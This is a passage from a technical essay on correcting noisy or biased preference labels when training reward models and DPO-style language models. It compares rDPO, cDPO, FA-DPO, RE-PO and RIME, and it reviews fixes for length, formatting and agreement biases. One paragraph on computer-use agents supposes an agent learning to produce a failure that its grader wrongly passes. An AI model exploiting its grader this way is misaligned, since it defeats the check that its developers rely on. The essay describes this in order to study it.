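Apart from a constant, this is the exact negative log-likelihood of the recorded choice when labels flip at rate ε. Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same expression in 2024 and set it aside as biased, because its average doesn't equal the clean DPO loss. That seems a poor reason. Its minimum is still in the right place, at (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and its push at z = −4 is only 0.05. (cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this likelihood loss, which is how Chowdhury and colleagues derive it.)

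### Why one rate cannot reverse a majority

In the running example, the average flip rate over both directions is 31.25%. Suppose a careful audit gives the trainer exactly this figure. Applying it to A's recorded share gives

(0.4625 − 0.3125) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.15 / 0.375 = 0.40

The correct value for A is 75%, and the raw data put it at 46%. The correction moved A further from the truth, even though it was based on an accurate count of the errors. With the penalty β at 0.1, training on the corrected choices multiplies the odds of B against A by about 58, compared with 4.5 for the raw choices.

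A lower assumed rate does less damage, but no rate below one half puts A ahead. Subtracting one half from the corrected share gives

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − 2ε)

For any ε between zero and one half, 1 − 2ε is positive and less than one. Dividing q − ½ by 1 − 2ε therefore makes it larger without changing its sign, so a uniform correction always strengthens whatever most raters chose. cDPO multiplies q − ½ by 1 − 2ε instead, which weakens the majority but can't reverse it either.

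| Assumed flip rate | A's share after cDPO | A's share after rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw data) | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| 10% | 47.0% | 45.3% |
| 20% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| 31.25% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| 45% | 49.6% | 12.5% |

An error rate of 57.5% would give A its correct 75%, but it would also reverse all the other majorities in the dataset, including the ones that raters got right.

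The proof treats each pair of answers separately, but a real reward model shares its parameters across comparisons. Changing the loss could therefore alter a ranking indirectly, by changing which comparisons the model fits well. There is no reason to expect these changes to make the rankings more accurate.

Trainers can't learn the error rate ε by choosing the value that best predicts held-out choices. Chowdhury and colleagues chose it this way for their dialogue experiment on HH-RLHF, trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and keeping 0.1. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and with enough data and a flexible model, every ε below one half gives the same ranking. So the winning value probably reflects how training went more than how often raters erred. The held-out choices also come from the same kind of rater, so a model that copies their errors scores well. Published rules of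 thumb don't settle the value of ε either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rDPO formula and recommends an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 without giving a source, while both *ROPO* and Wang and colleagues put the noise in real preference data at 20 to 40%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the exact error rate doesn't matter as long as the trainer's guess is at least that high. They extend this to rates that vary between comparisons, where a single ε above the highest rate is enough. The argument depends on their assumption that the true preference is certain, so that every informed rater would choose the same answer. Overcorrecting is then harmless because support can't rise above 100%, but it distorts the estimated support when informed raters' tastes differ. If 75% of them prefer an answer and 10% of labels flip, the recorded share is 70%, and a guess of 30% raises the estimate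 to (0.70 − 0.30)/0.40, or 100%. In the running example, a guess of 40% would cover both flip rates and leave A with 31%.

### Symmetric losses when the flip rate varies

Symmetric losses don't use ε, so they can't apply the wrong one. But the rescaling by 1 − 2ε is harmless only if it is the same everywhere. If the flip rate on a comparison x is ε(x), in both directions, the average loss is

(1 − 2ε(x))ℓ(z) + ε(x)K

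and training in effect gives each comparison a weight of 1 − 2ε(x). A legal question on which raters flip 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.2, and a cookery question on which they flip 5% of the time gets 0.9.

These weights don't matter if they are all positive and the model can rank every comparison correctly at once, because minimising each term separately then gives the same answer whatever its weight. They matter when the model can't rank some comparisons correctly without misranking others. Suppose the shorter answer is better on 600 legal questions and the longer one on 400 cookery questions, and a reward model can't tell the subjects apart. It would learn to favour brevity from clean labels, by 600 to 400, but with these flip rates it learns to favour length, by 360 to 120. A large language model can tell law from cookery, so this failure is unlikely. It seems quite possible, though,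 that a model hasn't learned some subtler distinction between two kinds of question, in which case it would do worse on the kind that raters find harder, a weakness that ordinary training shares.

Directional errors are a bigger problem because the competing weights then fall on the same two answers. For A and B, the average loss is

0.75 × (1 − 0.80)ℓ(z) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.10)ℓ(−z) + constant = 0.15·ℓ(z) + 0.225·ℓ(−z) + constant

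Each informed rater who prefers A counts for 0.2 and each who prefers B counts for 0.9, so B wins however flexible the model is. SymPO's guarantee for asymmetric noise depends on swapping the answers' positions, which corrects for a habit of clicking on the left but not for a preference for confident tone.

### Experiments with random flips

Uniform noise does not reverse any majority, so a standard loss can sometimes work well without correction. On a two-dimensional test problem, Natarajan and colleagues found that an ordinary support-vector classifier scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% after they flipped 40% of the labels in each class. But noise can do more harm in preference data, because most comparisons have only one label and a large network can memorise it. A loss that discourages memorising can then help.

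Chowdhury and colleagues ran the first language-model tests of rDPO in 2024, with models that are now very old. GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, scoring more positive reviews higher. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner, leaving 10,000 for training, and flipped each label at random with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the noisy labels reached 0.88, and cDPO reached 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the unbiased loss again came first, at 0.94, but label smoothing (0.87) beat no correction (0.78).

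Nishimori and colleagues began with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is better. With 40% of labels flipped at random, reward models trained on the logistic loss picked the larger digit 58% of the time, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss and 71% for the ramp loss. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF with a Llama model of the same size, judged by GPT-5. The table gives win rates on HH-RLHF, which can be compared only within each study because the two groups used different reference answers.

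| Study | Labels flipped at random | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | The study's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | None | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.8 (sigmoid) |
| Nishimori and colleagues | 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid) |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 85.4 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 (UDPO) |
| Wang and colleagues | 40% | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 (UDPO) |

The studies agree that smoothing achieves little but disagree sharply about rDPO. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate and found no benefit, while Wang and colleagues found a gain of nearly 15 points at the same noise level. Part of the difference may be due to tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method and Nishimori and colleagues used one value of β throughout.

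I doubt that noise correction explains all of the gains Wang and colleagues report. On a dataset of text summaries with no added flips, rDPO scored 86% and DPO scored 72%. But IPO, which uses a squared loss and has no noise correction, scored 87%. The DPO baseline was weak there, and several changes to the loss would have improved on it.

In all these experiments the researchers flipped labels at random, with the same probability for every comparison. A single error rate is correct by construction only for this kind of noise, so the experiments test how well the losses limit memorising, but not how they handle errors that favour confident or agreeable answers. Im and Li bring the theory closer to practice in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* by analysing training that stops after a finite number of steps, and they describe how generalisation decays as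 mislabelling and uncertainty increase. Natarajan and colleagues had already identified noise that depends on the example as a harder problem for later work. Xu and colleagues point out in *When Human Preferences Flip* that cDPO's ε does not depend on the individual sample.

### Graders whose errors can be measured

The correction is better justified when a program does the grading and each task has a definite outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. For each of three operating systems, they set aside 840 tasks with known outcomes and counted the grader's mistakes on them. Raters' mistakes are harder to count because raters differ from one another and many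 of their choices are matters of taste.

Let e₊ be the share of successes that the grader fails and e₋ the share of failures that it passes. If r̃ is the grader's verdict, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

(r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

This is the same inversion as in the running example, with a separate error rate for each direction. If the grader fails 30% of successes and passes 10% of failures, a pass earns 1.5 and a fail earns −0.17. On average, successes then earn 1 and failures earn 0.

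| Share of tasks completed | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Trained on raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Trained on corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

These figures are for agents trained separately on each system, where correction added between 1.4 and 8.5 points. Removing bias can't easily explain that gain. If the two error rates are fixed and add up to less than one, the grader passes the agent more often whenever the agent succeeds more often, so training on the raw verdicts already rewards the right behaviour. The correction only scales and shifts those verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference to this kind of training in expectation, though it can affect stability. The gains may come from the size of the updates, or partly from chance, since the results give one figure per setup.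 When a single agent learned all three systems, and the separate error rates changed the balance between them, correction added only 1.4 to 2 points.

Measured error rates also go out of date. As the agent improves, it reaches screens that the calibration tasks didn't include, and the grader may misjudge those more often. If the grader regularly passes one kind of failure, such as a file saved in the wrong folder, correcting for an average error rate won't stop the agent from learning to produce that failure. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating the rates separately for each type of task or application.

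## Corrective losses with an error rate for each comparison

If the flip rate can vary between comparisons, a correction can reverse the majority where most raters are wrong and leave the other majorities unchanged. The rate of 57.5% that restores A's correct share in the running example could then apply only to that comparison. But someone has to identify the comparisons that need such a high rate. Two recent methods try to learn the rates during training, without audited answers. They do well when the rest of the data shows the model what a good answer looks like, and badly when most raters share an error or when the errors always favour the same kind of answer.

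### How FA-DPO learns flip rates

The more ambitious of the two is flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented in *When Human Preferences Flip* at the 2026 AAAI conference. Let p be the language model's current estimate of the probability that an informed rater would make the recorded choice. If raters flip with probability ε on this comparison, the recorded choice has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is

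L = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With one ε for the whole dataset, this is the UDPO loss of Wang and colleagues. FA-DPO instead computes ε for each comparison with a logistic regression:

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω · h)

Here h is a list of six numbers describing the comparison, and training sets the weights ω. The six numbers are the average and the absolute difference, across the two answers, of three properties. The first is length, since long answers are more work to read and may cause more errors. The second is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model and tends to be high for text that people find hard to follow. The third is the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each answer. If the two rewards are close, the model barely favors one answer over the other.

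During a warm-up, the language model learns from the comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the flip model then learns from the language model. The two models then alternate, each training for a few dozen batches on the same loss while the other stays fixed. While the language model is fixed, raising ε lowers the loss wherever p is below one half, so the flip model learns to predict flips on the kinds of comparison where the language model favours the response that raters rejected.

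While the flip model is fixed, the loss pushes the score gap towards the recorded choice with strength

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

The first factor is the push of ordinary DPO. The second factor shrinks that push as ε rises and reverses its sign when ε passes one half. The table gives the push for three values of z, the model's score gap in favour of the recorded choice.

| Estimated flip rate | Model strongly disagrees with the label (z = −4) | Model is undecided (z = 0) | Model strongly agrees (z = 4) |
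|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

At an error rate of 50%, a label carries no information and has no effect on the loss. Above 50%, the loss trains the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

### Tests with artificial flips

Xu and colleagues first trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two public datasets. UltraFeedback contains AI feedback on answers to varied prompts, and they removed pairs with nearly equal scores before flipping any labels. In HH_Golden, the chosen and rejected answers are so different in kind that a model can easily learn to tell them apart.

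The added flips came from a second logistic model, which used the same kinds of feature and started from random weights. The model was adjusted until the desired share of comparisons had a flip probability of at least 80%, and all of those comparisons were then flipped. FA-DPO had to find the flips using only the length features. The table shows how often each trained model scored the better answer higher on test comparisons without added flips.

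| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

Larger models gave similar results on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% with Mistral-7B, while none of the other methods passed 67%.

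FA-DPO did slightly better with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, which would be very surprising if the flips were random, because random flips destroy information. Here the features determined which labels were wrong, so a corrector that learns the rule can restore every wrong label, and almost no information was lost. The corrector's only input was length, yet its predictions clearly separated the flipped comparisons from the rest, so length probably determined most of the flips. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can find errors that follow a simple pattern in the features it is given, but not that raters' errors follow such a pattern.

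The gains in accuracy also overstate how much the models' answers improve. A language model judged the trained models' answers against those of the starting model. On UltraFeedback prompts, ordinary DPO won 67.0% of the time with no added flips and 64.4% with 40% flipped, although its accuracy had fallen to near chance. FA-DPO won 66.9% and 69.8%, respectively. But the difference between the methods was much larger on HH_Golden, where DPO's win rate fell from 87.0% to 26.9% and FA-DPO's fell from 88.7% to 78.6%.

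The columns without added flips come closest to a test on natural errors. FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 4.8 points above DPO's, but its win rate was no better. The test labels also came from the same source as the training labels, so any error found in both would count as correct.

### Learning from the comparisons raters get right

FA-DPO receives no correct answers, so it must infer which labels are wrong from the other labels. Suppose a dataset has 800 comparisons between short answers, where raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, and 200 between long answers, where they lose track and choose it only 20% of the time. The rule "accurate answers are better" fits 760 of the 1,000 choices, and a language model is likely to learn it during the warm-up. Its predictions then differ from 160 of the 200 labels on long answers. The flip model raises ε for long answers, and once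 ε passes one half, training reverses those labels.

The method has extrapolated from short answers, where raters were reliable, to long ones, where they weren't. With 800 long comparisons and 200 short ones, the same procedure would learn that inaccurate answers are better, and would then wrongly correct the short comparisons that raters got right. Even with the original numbers, informed people might want something different from long answers, and the recorded choices would be the same, for the reasons given in the section on identifiability. FA-DPO in effect assumes that one standard of quality applies throughout and that raters follow it on most of the data. This assumption is often reasonable, but it can't be confirmed from the comparisons.

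In an experiment on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, FA-DPO with the warm-up reached 97 to 99% accuracy, depending on how long each model trained before training switched to the other. Without the warm-up, accuracy was 77 to 85%, about the same as the 83.5% for ordinary DPO. The warm-up must also end before the language model memorises the wrong labels. Networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, and once a language model has learned the wrong labels on long answers, its predictions no longer differ from them.

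Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first is that if the flip rates are correct, minimising the FA-DPO loss on flipped data gives the same result as minimising the DPO loss on clean data. The second is that if the language model's preference probabilities are correct, the flip model's weights converge quickly to their correct values, though a trainer who already had those probabilities wouldn't need a flip model. Xu and colleagues present the second theorem as a justification for alternating between training the two models. But each theorem assumes that one model is already correct, so neither shows that the procedure will find the right answer when both start out wrong.

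### Errors that favour the longer answer

Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, because the order of answers in a dataset can be arbitrary. These features include the average and the absolute difference of the answers' lengths, perplexities and rewards. The flip model can therefore represent raters making more mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not raters favouring the longer answer.

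To see the consequence, let length take the place of tone in the running example. Raters flip 40% of the time when their checked preference is for the shorter answer and 5% of the time when it is for the longer one. In one comparison the true answer is the shorter, and in another it is the longer. In both, 75% of informed raters prefer the true answer. Its recorded share is 46.25% in the first comparison and

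0.95 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 81.25%

in the second. If the comparisons don't happen to differ in perplexity or reward, FA-DPO must give them the same ε.

| Flip rate given to both | Corrected share for the true answer when it is shorter | Corrected share for the true answer when it is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 81% |
| 10% | 45% | 89% |
| 57.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Correct result | 75% | 75% |

No single flip rate corrects both estimates. The second comparison would need a rate of −12.5%, because the errors there increase support for the true answer. A positive rate below one half makes both estimates worse, and the rate that corrects the first badly distorts the second. The consistency theorem has the same limitation because its proof uses a single rate for both directions of error on each comparison.

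Two rates per comparison remove the problem. Let p now be the share of informed raters who prefer A, the true answer in the original example. The loss becomes

if the rater chose A: −log[(1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p)]

if the rater chose B: −log[ε_A·p + (1 − ε_B)(1 − p)]

With ε_A = 0.40 and ε_B = 0.05, the model predicts a recorded share of 0.05 + 0.55p for A. This equals the observed 46.25% when p is 0.75, so the correction recovers the informed preference exactly.

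If the trainer swaps the two correct error rates, the predicted share is 0.40 + 0.55p, and the best estimate of p is 0.11. With the penalty β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of B against A by about 830 million, compared with 4.5 for the raw choices. The training loss does not reveal the mistake, because the correct and swapped assignments both predict a recorded share of exactly 46.25% and reach an average loss of 0.690.

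A developer could easily add which answer is longer to the flip model's inputs, but training would then have to divide raters' attraction to length between taste and error, and ordinary comparisons don't contain enough information to do that. Using the blind features avoids the problem because all of the attraction is then counted as taste.

### Estimating the reliability of raters

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability for each rater instead of a flip rate for each kind of comparison. Rater k has reliability η, the probability that the recorded choice matches the noise-free preference. The method alternates between two steps, following an old statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. It first estimates the probability w that a given label is correct:

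w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

It then trains the language model with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice, and moves the rater's reliability η towards the average w of their labels. If η is 0.9, w is 0.90 when the model gives the recorded choice a 50% chance, 0.50 when it gives it a 10% chance, and 0.16 when it gives it a 2% chance.

For raters with a reliability above one half, the formulas of Cao and colleagues never train the model away from the recorded choice. The push towards that choice is w − p, and w is always larger than p for these raters, so a suspicious label has little effect but doesn't reverse training. This contradicts their explanation that a low w reverses training, towards the true preference. The push also equals that of FA-DPO with ε = 1 − η, so RE-PO applied to DPO is the same correction with a flip rate that depends on the rater rather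 than the answers.

Cao and colleagues treated all labels in their main experiments as the work of one person because the datasets didn't identify the raters. They therefore learned a single flip rate during training, which can't put A ahead of B if it stays below one half. The method still raised the length-adjusted win rate of all eight combinations of model and training method on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers. Mistral-7B with DPO improved most, from 28.5% to 35.5%. Plain label smoothing did better in two of the eight. The Mistral result also depended on the initial guess at reliability. A guess of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%.

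MultiPref, which does identify its 227 raters, allowed a fuller test. Win rates rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. RE-PO gave most raters a high reliability and a minority a much lower one, whatever the starting estimate. Cao and colleagues regard that minority as noisy. Some of them probably were careless, but raters with unusual tastes or more knowledge than the rest would also receive low scores.

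RE-PO is likely to give knowledgeable raters low scores when most raters share an error. Suppose seven raters in ten trust a confident tone, which leads them to the false answer on a fifth of the comparisons. The other three know the facts, and everybody also slips one time in ten. If the language model learns the majority's choice throughout, the misled raters agree with it 90% of the time. The informed raters agree with it 90% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons and 10% of the time on the rest, or 74% overall, so RE-PO treats them as less reliable. When the model is undecided, each of their labels has a push of 0.24, against 0.40 for a misled rater's. On the disputed comparisons, this raises the majority for the false answer from 66% to about 74%. If tone decided more than half of all comparisons, the informed raters' reliability would fall below one half, and RE-PO would begin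 to train against their choices.

The convergence theorem for RE-PO doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the language model already matches the true preferences. Under that assumption, the estimates approach each rater's true reliability. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to place high confidence in wrong labels. They saw no such failure in their experiments, and in a check with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. That check used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and the researchers controlled the noise in each rater's copy of the data, so it didn't test what happens when most raters share a false belief.

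The labels that RE-PO rated least likely to be correct also suggest that it mainly catches visible faults. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The "chosen" answer gave the right number and then rambled through a series of unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct. Anyone who reads both answers, or a competent language model, can see the problem, but a confident falsehood about contract law is much harder to detect.

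### When wrong labels agree with the model

Both methods use the model's disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. So does RIME, an older method from robotics, which keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and flips those that strongly conflict with them. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on features. A program used the true scores to choose between pairs of short clips, the researchers corrupted its choices, and simulated robots learned to walk or run from the corrupted choices. The researchers compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which make no attempt to deal with noise.

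Some versions of the corruption flipped labels mainly on similar clips, others on clips that differed greatly in the force applied to the joints, and others on clips whose predicted scores were almost equal. Hybrid versions combined two of these criteria. The table shows average final scores for the running task, HalfCheetah, with 40% of labels flipped.

| Where the flips fell | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
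|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Where the reward model was least certain | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Where the clips were similar and the model uncertain | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME performed best of the four methods against random flips, but the robot learned nothing when the same number of flips fell where the reward model was uncertain. This is probably because an uncertain model's predictions don't strongly contradict any label, so wrong labels pass the filter and shape its later predictions. Methods without a filter degraded less.

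Li and colleagues conclude that methods without noise handling can outperform RIME in most settings. By their count, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But a method no better than its three rivals would fail to come first 75% of the time. RIME also does better on the final scores in their tables. Leaving out random flips, it had the highest average in 4 of 28 settings on HalfCheetah, 15 of 28 on Walker and 20 of 28 on Quadruped. Each average comes from only five runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a filter designed for random errors can fail completely on other kinds of error, and that success against random flips doesn't predict when it will.

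Which comparisons have errors can matter more than how many do. In one experiment, a small vision-language model chose between images of a pole balancing on a cart, and 46% of its choices were wrong. An agent trained on these choices still learned the task fairly well, scoring −201, whereas one trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images where the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so the wrong labels did little to mislead the agent.

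Li and colleagues' formula describes where errors fall, but it makes a flip equally likely whichever clip is really better, so it doesn't represent raters who always favour one feature. The problem with filters may be more serious for language models. Once a reward model has learned to favour a confident tone, it will agree with a label that favours a confident falsehood. The filter will then keep that label and may flip labels that contradict the model.

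On the Walker task with errors on similar clips, the researchers also tried using outside knowledge of the errors to discard the most similar pairs before training. This consistently beat RIME when they knew how many labels were wrong and discarded that share. When they didn't know the number, they kept only the least similar half of the comparisons, which still helped at noise rates of 30 and 40%. The approach works when the model can learn the same thing from the remaining comparisons. If raters are misled about contract law, discarding the legal questions stops the model from learning the error, but the model may not be able to learn the law from other questions.

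### Exact flip rates and long training

A corrective loss can fail even if the trainer knows every flip rate exactly. Feng and colleagues corrupted the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and then trained image classifiers on them. They used forward correction, the general form of the two-rate loss above, and supplied the exact probabilities with which they had corrupted the labels. Accuracy on clean test images peaked early, at a higher level than without correction, but fell as training continued until the corrected classifier was no better than the uncorrected one.

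The cause is easiest to see in a comparison with a single label. With the correct rates from the running example, the loss is −log(0.05 + 0.55p) if the rater chose A and −log(0.95 − 0.55p) if the rater chose B. The first is lowest when p is 1 and the second when p is 0. The best fit to one label therefore treats the rater's choice as certainly correct, even though the formula contains the right flip rates. This happens in any two-way choice where the two rates add up to less than one. The model reaches the estimate of 75% only when it has to fit many choices, some for A and some for B, with a single value of p that balances their opposing effects on the loss. A network large enough to memorize each comparison can fit every label separately, so it ends up reproducing the recorded labels.

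Early in training the network hasn't yet memorised individual examples and relies on patterns they share, which is why the correction works for a while. (The result is different if a flip rate is correctly above one half. The best fit to a single label is then the opposite of the recorded choice. This may help explain why FA-DPO held up so well against flips that were certain to occur.)

Feng and colleagues found two kinds of remedy. The first was to start from a pretrained network and train it with mixup, which blends images and their labels to make memorising harder. On CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, forward correction scored 79.8%, hardly more than the 79.4% without correction, while correction with both additions scored 88.8%. Much of that gain did not depend on correction, since mixup without any correction reached 87.1%. The second remedy was to collect more labels for each image.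 As the number rose from one to ten, the accuracy of correction approached that of a method that used knowledge of which labels were clean.

Feng and colleagues tested only image classification, but much of the mechanism carries over to preferences, because most comparisons have a single label, language models can memorise, and FA-DPO and RE-PO use the same kind of likelihood. The main difference is the length of training. Xu and colleagues started from a pretrained model that they had already fine-tuned and made one pass over the comparisons, and a single pass gives a model much less opportunity to memorise. A full collapse therefore seems unlikely in such training. It is a more realistic danger when a developer trains on a small set of expensive comparisons many times. Extra ratings would help there too, but only if the raters make their mistakes independently.

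A trainer who has the right rates can also look for the early peak by computing the corrected loss on held-out comparisons, where memorising doesn't help. The held-out choices don't need an audit, but the check depends on accurate rates. If the two rates are swapped, a model that gives A 11% support gets a held-out loss of 0.690, the same as a correctly trained model gets with the right rates.

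## Removing a bias towards a named feature

FA-DPO has to infer which comparisons raters got wrong, and it can't represent raters who favour the longer answer. A trainer who already suspects length, formatting or agreement with the user can name the feature and specify the direction in which it biases raters. The correction can then differ between the two directions, as the running example requires. Researchers have tried adding the feature to the Bradley–Terry regression, training on rewritten answers, reweighting the data, and adjusting the scores of a finished reward model. With any of these methods, the trainer still has to decide how much of the feature's influence is a mistake, and removing too much can do as much harm as removing too little.

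### Adding the feature to the regression

The most direct approach is to fit the additive model described earlier for tone, replacing tone with the suspect feature. The trainer estimates the answers' scores together with γ, the pull of the feature on raters, and then discards γ. Comparisons alone can't separate the scores from γ if every answer has its own free score, so the regression has to restrict the scores. Leaderboards do this by giving each chatbot one score for all its answers. The estimate of γ then comes from votes on answers where a chatbot used more or less of the feature than usual.

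Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted such a model to about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site. When bold text was the only feature in the model, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added four other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and several measures of language. An 11% increase in odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so the size of each correction depends on which other features the trainer includes.

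The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places, but the new order may be no better. For 38 chatbots, Zilinskas and colleagues could compare the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that doesn't use arena votes. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The small drop after correcting for formatting could easily be due to chance. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and warn that controlling for length can remove real quality along with bias. Giving each chatbot a single score controls for its average quality, but not for differences in quality between its answers. If a chatbot writes more when it has more to say, γ includes the value of the extra content.

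A reward model scores each answer from its text, so it can learn to favour length or formatting without a separate term for either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a penalty during training. A small second network tries to predict, from the reward model's internal representation of two answers, whether the chosen one is longer, and the penalty grows as its predictions improve. This modestly lowered the correlation between length and score on a standard benchmark, from 0.53 to 0.47. Chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), yet ordinary training still produced a reward model that favoured length. A trainer therefore can't infer the direction of a model's bias from averages in the data.

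### Training on rewritten answers

Rewriting an answer so that only the suspect feature changes tests for a bias more cleanly than a regression does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the paper compares the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

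The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models were close to that, but the language-model judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs.

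To correct the reward models, the researchers took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and added an exaggerated version of it to the *rejected* answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary comparisons. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
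|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the increases for lists and agreement to overcorrection, since the models hadn't favoured those features more than people did. With only 100 pairs per feature, neither increase is distinguishable from chance.

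The design of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. Let d be the difference in quality between the two answers and c the model's score for the feature. The loss on each new pair is −log σ(d − c), which keeps falling as c falls below zero. Pairs in which the feature always loses therefore train the model to penalize the feature, when the aim was for it to have no effect on the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of pair but keeps only those where the chosen answer is still better in substance. This makes the labels more reliable, but the feature still always loses. A better design would also add the feature to some of the winning answers, or include ties between two versions of one answer. Moya and colleagues (2026) prove, in a simplified model, that such ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features without weakening what the model learns about relevant ones.

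Human choices are also an imperfect target, since raters may share the bias. The test of agreement asked for opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so it doesn't cover false factual beliefs. Choosing the agreeable answer on such questions may have been a matter of taste.

### Deleting and reweighting comparisons

A trainer could instead remove the comparisons that teach the bias. Li and colleagues tested this on about 72,000 comparisons, to which they had added a small number of misleading ones. An answer in bold type beat an identical plain one in 0.7% of the training pairs, and an answer formatted as a list won for no good reason in another 1.4%. Ordinary training on this mixture produced a strong preference for formatting. The table compares ordinary training with three alternatives: training after deleting the format-biased comparisons, an earlier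 method that penalises a linear correlation between format and score, and Li and colleagues' own penalty. The last column averages the four parts of RewardBench.

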